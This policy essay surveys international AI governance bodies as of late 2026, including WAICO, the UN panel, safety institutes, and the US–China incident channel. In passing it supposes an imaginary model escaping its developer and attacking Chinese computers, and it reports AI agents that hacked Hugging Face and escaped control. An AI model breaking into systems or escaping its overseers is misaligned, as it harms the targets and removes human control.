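By the end of November 2026, governments had set up several international bodies for AI, but hardly any could make a frontier developer do anything. The main exception is the European Union, whose officials can demand information from developers and fine them under the AI Act. This makes the EU the nearest thing to a working transnational body for AI. But its power over a company depends on that company wanting to sell in Europe. The Act also doesn't cover military AI, so it couldn't stop a government from racing to build superintelligence.

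The other arrangements have much less power.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Can it require anything? | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 countries, including China and Russia | No announced duties for developers | No announced power | No announced power |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | No | No | No |
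| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the US and the EU | No | Only if a developer agrees | No |
| G7 and OECD reporting scheme | Companies that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire | No | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The EU and countries in and beyond Europe | Human-rights protections in national law | No; governments report on themselves | No |
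| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | Undefined warnings about incidents | No | No |

None of these could stop an American company from training Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections. The institutes could test Heron if the company let them, and the OECD could publish the company's own account of its safety work. If Heron escaped the company's control and attacked Chinese computers, an American official could use the new channel to warn Beijing.

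### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind. The Global Partnership on AI is older but was not created by a treaty.

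Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that the founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and Serbia. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* matches those regional totals and includes no EU or G7 members. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July.

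A signature usually doesn't bind a country until it ratifies the agreement. China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, Xinhua reported. Three days later, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first member to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that work to set it up was continuing.

The ministry's summary of the agreement describes an independent organisation that follows the UN Charter and promotes beneficial, safe and fair AI. It mentions no limits on AI models, no inspectors and no penalties. It also leaves out how members vote and how many must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The summary is short and may omit important clauses, but it would probably mention a right to inspect data centres, because China would have had to accept foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

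WAICO's announced work doesn't need such powers. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and more equal access to AI.

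Xi Jinping made more specific offers at the conference after the signing. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and deploy its AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It would also set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. China made these promises itself, so their delivery doesn't depend on WAICO.

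For a country like Laos or Zambia, that is a reasonable bargain. Neither is close to training a frontier model, so a limit on training runs would barely restrict them, but it would also help them only indirectly. Trained engineers and better flood warnings are useful straight away. WAICO could eventually matter for safety too, if its technical standards included tests for dangerous capabilities. But so far it looks like a body for sharing benefits and setting standards, with China as its host and by far its strongest AI power.

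### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025. One is a panel of 40 experts who assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and look for consensus. The panel's annual reports go to the Dialogue, which the UN planned to hold in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, Xinhua reported. Neither body can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

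The panel resembles the IPCC-style body that Ho and colleagues doubted could reach a real consensus. American and Chinese policy advisers disagree about how near AGI is, and a joint assessment by the panel might still narrow that disagreement if scientists in both countries trusted it. But the panel can't examine the military uses of AI, where the two countries come closest to an arms race.

The UN's great advantage is that nearly every country belongs to it. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not be left to govern AI. Most people in poorer countries would probably agree with him. However, only that handful could slow the race, and a vote by everyone else wouldn't make them do it.

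### Shared tests, voluntary reports and a human-rights treaty

National AI safety and security institutes, which are mostly government bodies that study and test AI models, formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fairly describes its work.

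In the network's first joint exercise, experts from several institutes ran the same kinds of tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results considerably. Mutual recognition depends on consistent methods, because if a British test and a Singaporean test of the same model produce different results, neither government has much reason to accept the other's.

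The network gives its members no power over companies. An institute that wants to examine an unreleased model needs the developer's permission, unless a national law says otherwise. China was not a founding member, so the network can't reassure Americans about unreleased Chinese models.

The G7 countries asked companies to describe their own safety work. In October 2023 they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme based on the code. Companies answer questions about how they identify risks, test their models and protect them from theft. The OECD publishes the answers, but nobody audits them. The scheme lets careful companies show their work, but it doesn't stop a careless company from writing a reassuring report or not taking part.

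Voluntary rules sometimes gain influence later. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) gives the example of the OECD's AI Principles, which were non-binding in 2019, but by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them and national strategies referred to them. Governments are more willing, though, to repeat a principle such as fairness or accountability than to let in inspectors. The OECD's reporting scheme might have more effect if national laws copied its questions and punished false answers.

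The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further and written a treaty on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. European countries, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed it, and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The entry gives no date on which the treaty took effect for the EU.

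Countries that join promise to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI, and to address the risks to them from private companies' use of it. For example, if a public body uses AI in deciding to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to challenge the decision. But the convention excludes national defence, and governments don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security. It therefore does very little about a race to build superintelligence, which either government could call a matter of national security.

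### What the United States and China have agreed

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. China said it was willing to help create global standards and complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments mentioned the agreement in their accounts of the meeting, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm*.

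In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the White House didn't say what counted as an incident or what each side had to report. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

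The missing definition matters. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power station, the United States would presumably be expected to warn China. It is less clear whether a warning would be expected if the agents broke into another American company, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials might still want to know, because the same agents could attack a Chinese company next, but American officials might not want to tell them how the agents escaped.

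A quick warning could prevent a dangerous mistake. Chinese officers who found AI agents inside a power station might think the American military had sent them. But a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to blame a runaway AI, so a warning would be much more convincing if it came with evidence, such as records of what the agents had done. The two governments haven't announced any plan to share such records.

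Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up the direct channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that the two sides expected to discuss testing models before release. This may be the most useful part of the plan, because the two countries could compare testing methods without showing each other their models, and they would need common tests before they could verify a stricter agreement.

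Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military AI, but his wording was ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He then said that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

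These three versions would affect a drone that chooses its own targets differently. The first seems to require a person to take part in each attack. Under the last, an officer could start the operation and let the drone do the rest. Nobody has explained what counts as "major" either. Even if a person had to approve every strike, an officer with a few seconds to decide might accept whatever the machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted by VOA, agrees with the two leaders' aim but warns that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way unless governments set clear limits.

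The understanding didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, a much more general aim. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered fewer decisions, but there was less doubt about what the two leaders had accepted, because both governments confirmed it in similar terms.

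Both militaries also have reasons to keep the understanding loose. Liao says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. In September the US defense secretary had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The United States had also tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit. Bessent saw no conflict in this, saying the United States had to stay ahead in AI so that its companies could defend it against attacks that used Chinese models. This is a security dilemma, because China could just as easily describe its own AI programme as a defence against the United States.

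### What governments say they want

The US government accepts talks with China but opposes an international authority over AI. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the talks must not drift towards global governance, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. But Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

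Of the designs researchers have proposed, certification might be the easiest for such a government to accept, but American officials would probably see the threat of losing a certificate as the kind of foreign control they reject. A small agreement with China on how to test models looks more realistic while Trump is president.

American policy could also change. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Her party had just won both houses of Congress. But one representative's post doesn't show what the party will do, and Congress alone couldn't negotiate a treaty with China.

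China's government, by contrast, says it wants global governance. Its action plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". In Shanghai, Xi promised to keep AI safe and controllable while balancing security with development. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states that includes China, uses similar language in a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The text also emphasises respect for national sovereignty and voluntary support for AI projects.

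China's version of global governance is mostly about spreading AI more widely, under rules that each government applies at home, and doesn't involve slowing development. Its support for WAICO is thus weak evidence that it would accept a limit on training runs or foreign inspectors in its data centres. An American government that rejects globalist control and a Chinese government that insists on sovereignty would probably both refuse such inspectors, even though they disagree about whether global governance is a good idea.

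The EU is the most willing to make binding law, and it also supports the new UN bodies. Denmark, speaking for the EU in the General Assembly, welcomed them mainly as a way to share knowledge and help developing countries build their abilities. The EU's laws give it limited influence over superintelligence because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Denying them European customers wouldn't stop them from training a model elsewhere.

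The United Kingdom has preferred summits and technical testing. It hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China signed a declaration about the risks of advanced AI. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the Paris summit, which China signed. The British government said the text was not practical enough on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

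Countries with less computing power tend to worry more about missing out on AI than about a race to superintelligence. Iraq spoke at the UN for China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries. It called for fair access to AI and for rules that kept the gap between countries from widening, and it wanted developing countries to participate fully in writing those rules. The African Union has made similar demands since 2022, according to Turobov.

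### Do rival bodies help or divide?

Turobov thinks having many bodies is a strength, because if one is deadlocked, governments can still work through another. His project examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO and the African Union. The researchers expected competition between the United States and China to have divided these bodies, but found that they largely agreed on what governance should achieve, such as data protection and accountability for decisions made by algorithms.

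The bodies often pursue the same goal by different means. APEC, a group of economies around the Pacific, and ASEAN, the group of Southeast Asian countries, both want AI decisions to be accountable. APEC stresses human authority over those decisions, while ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov argues that countries could accept each other's methods if they gave equivalent protection, which would extend mutual recognition from single tests to whole systems of rules.

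This is a good argument for everyday uses of AI. A bank in Malaysia and a bank in France can protect their customers in different ways without endangering each other. But agreement between policy documents doesn't show that anyone has followed them. The argument is also much weaker for superintelligence. If nine bodies support accountability and none can examine a secret training run, a tenth that also supports it adds very little. Turobov also praises the G20 for keeping AI governance apart from geopolitical tension, but less than three months after his article appeared, the United States, which held the G20 presidency that year, reportedly asked the group to stay out of AI governance.

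WAICO could divide the world if it developed standards that conflicted with Western ones. Outsiders could lose sales, as with the regional standards that Chen and Mattoo studied. An American developer might have to design one version of a product for WAICO's members and another for Europe. Smaller countries would also have to divide their few AI experts among more meetings. And if the United States treated WAICO as a Chinese project, it might reject a useful safety test simply because WAICO had adopted it.

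So far countries haven't had to choose sides. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of AI institutes, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention. By the end of July, seven Southeast Asian countries had signed up to WAICO, but Singapore, the region's member of the institutes' network, had not. Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai and called WAICO a natural development of Xi's earlier proposals. However, China Economic Review cites a report that WAICO was meant to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

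Countries that belong to more than one group could connect them. Kenya could propose that WAICO adopt the testing methods the institutes have already tried together. If Chinese and American laboratories then got the same result from the same test on an open-weight model, each government would have a reason to take the other's testing a little more seriously. Both might agree to such a test because neither would have to reveal a secret model or accept a foreign inspector.
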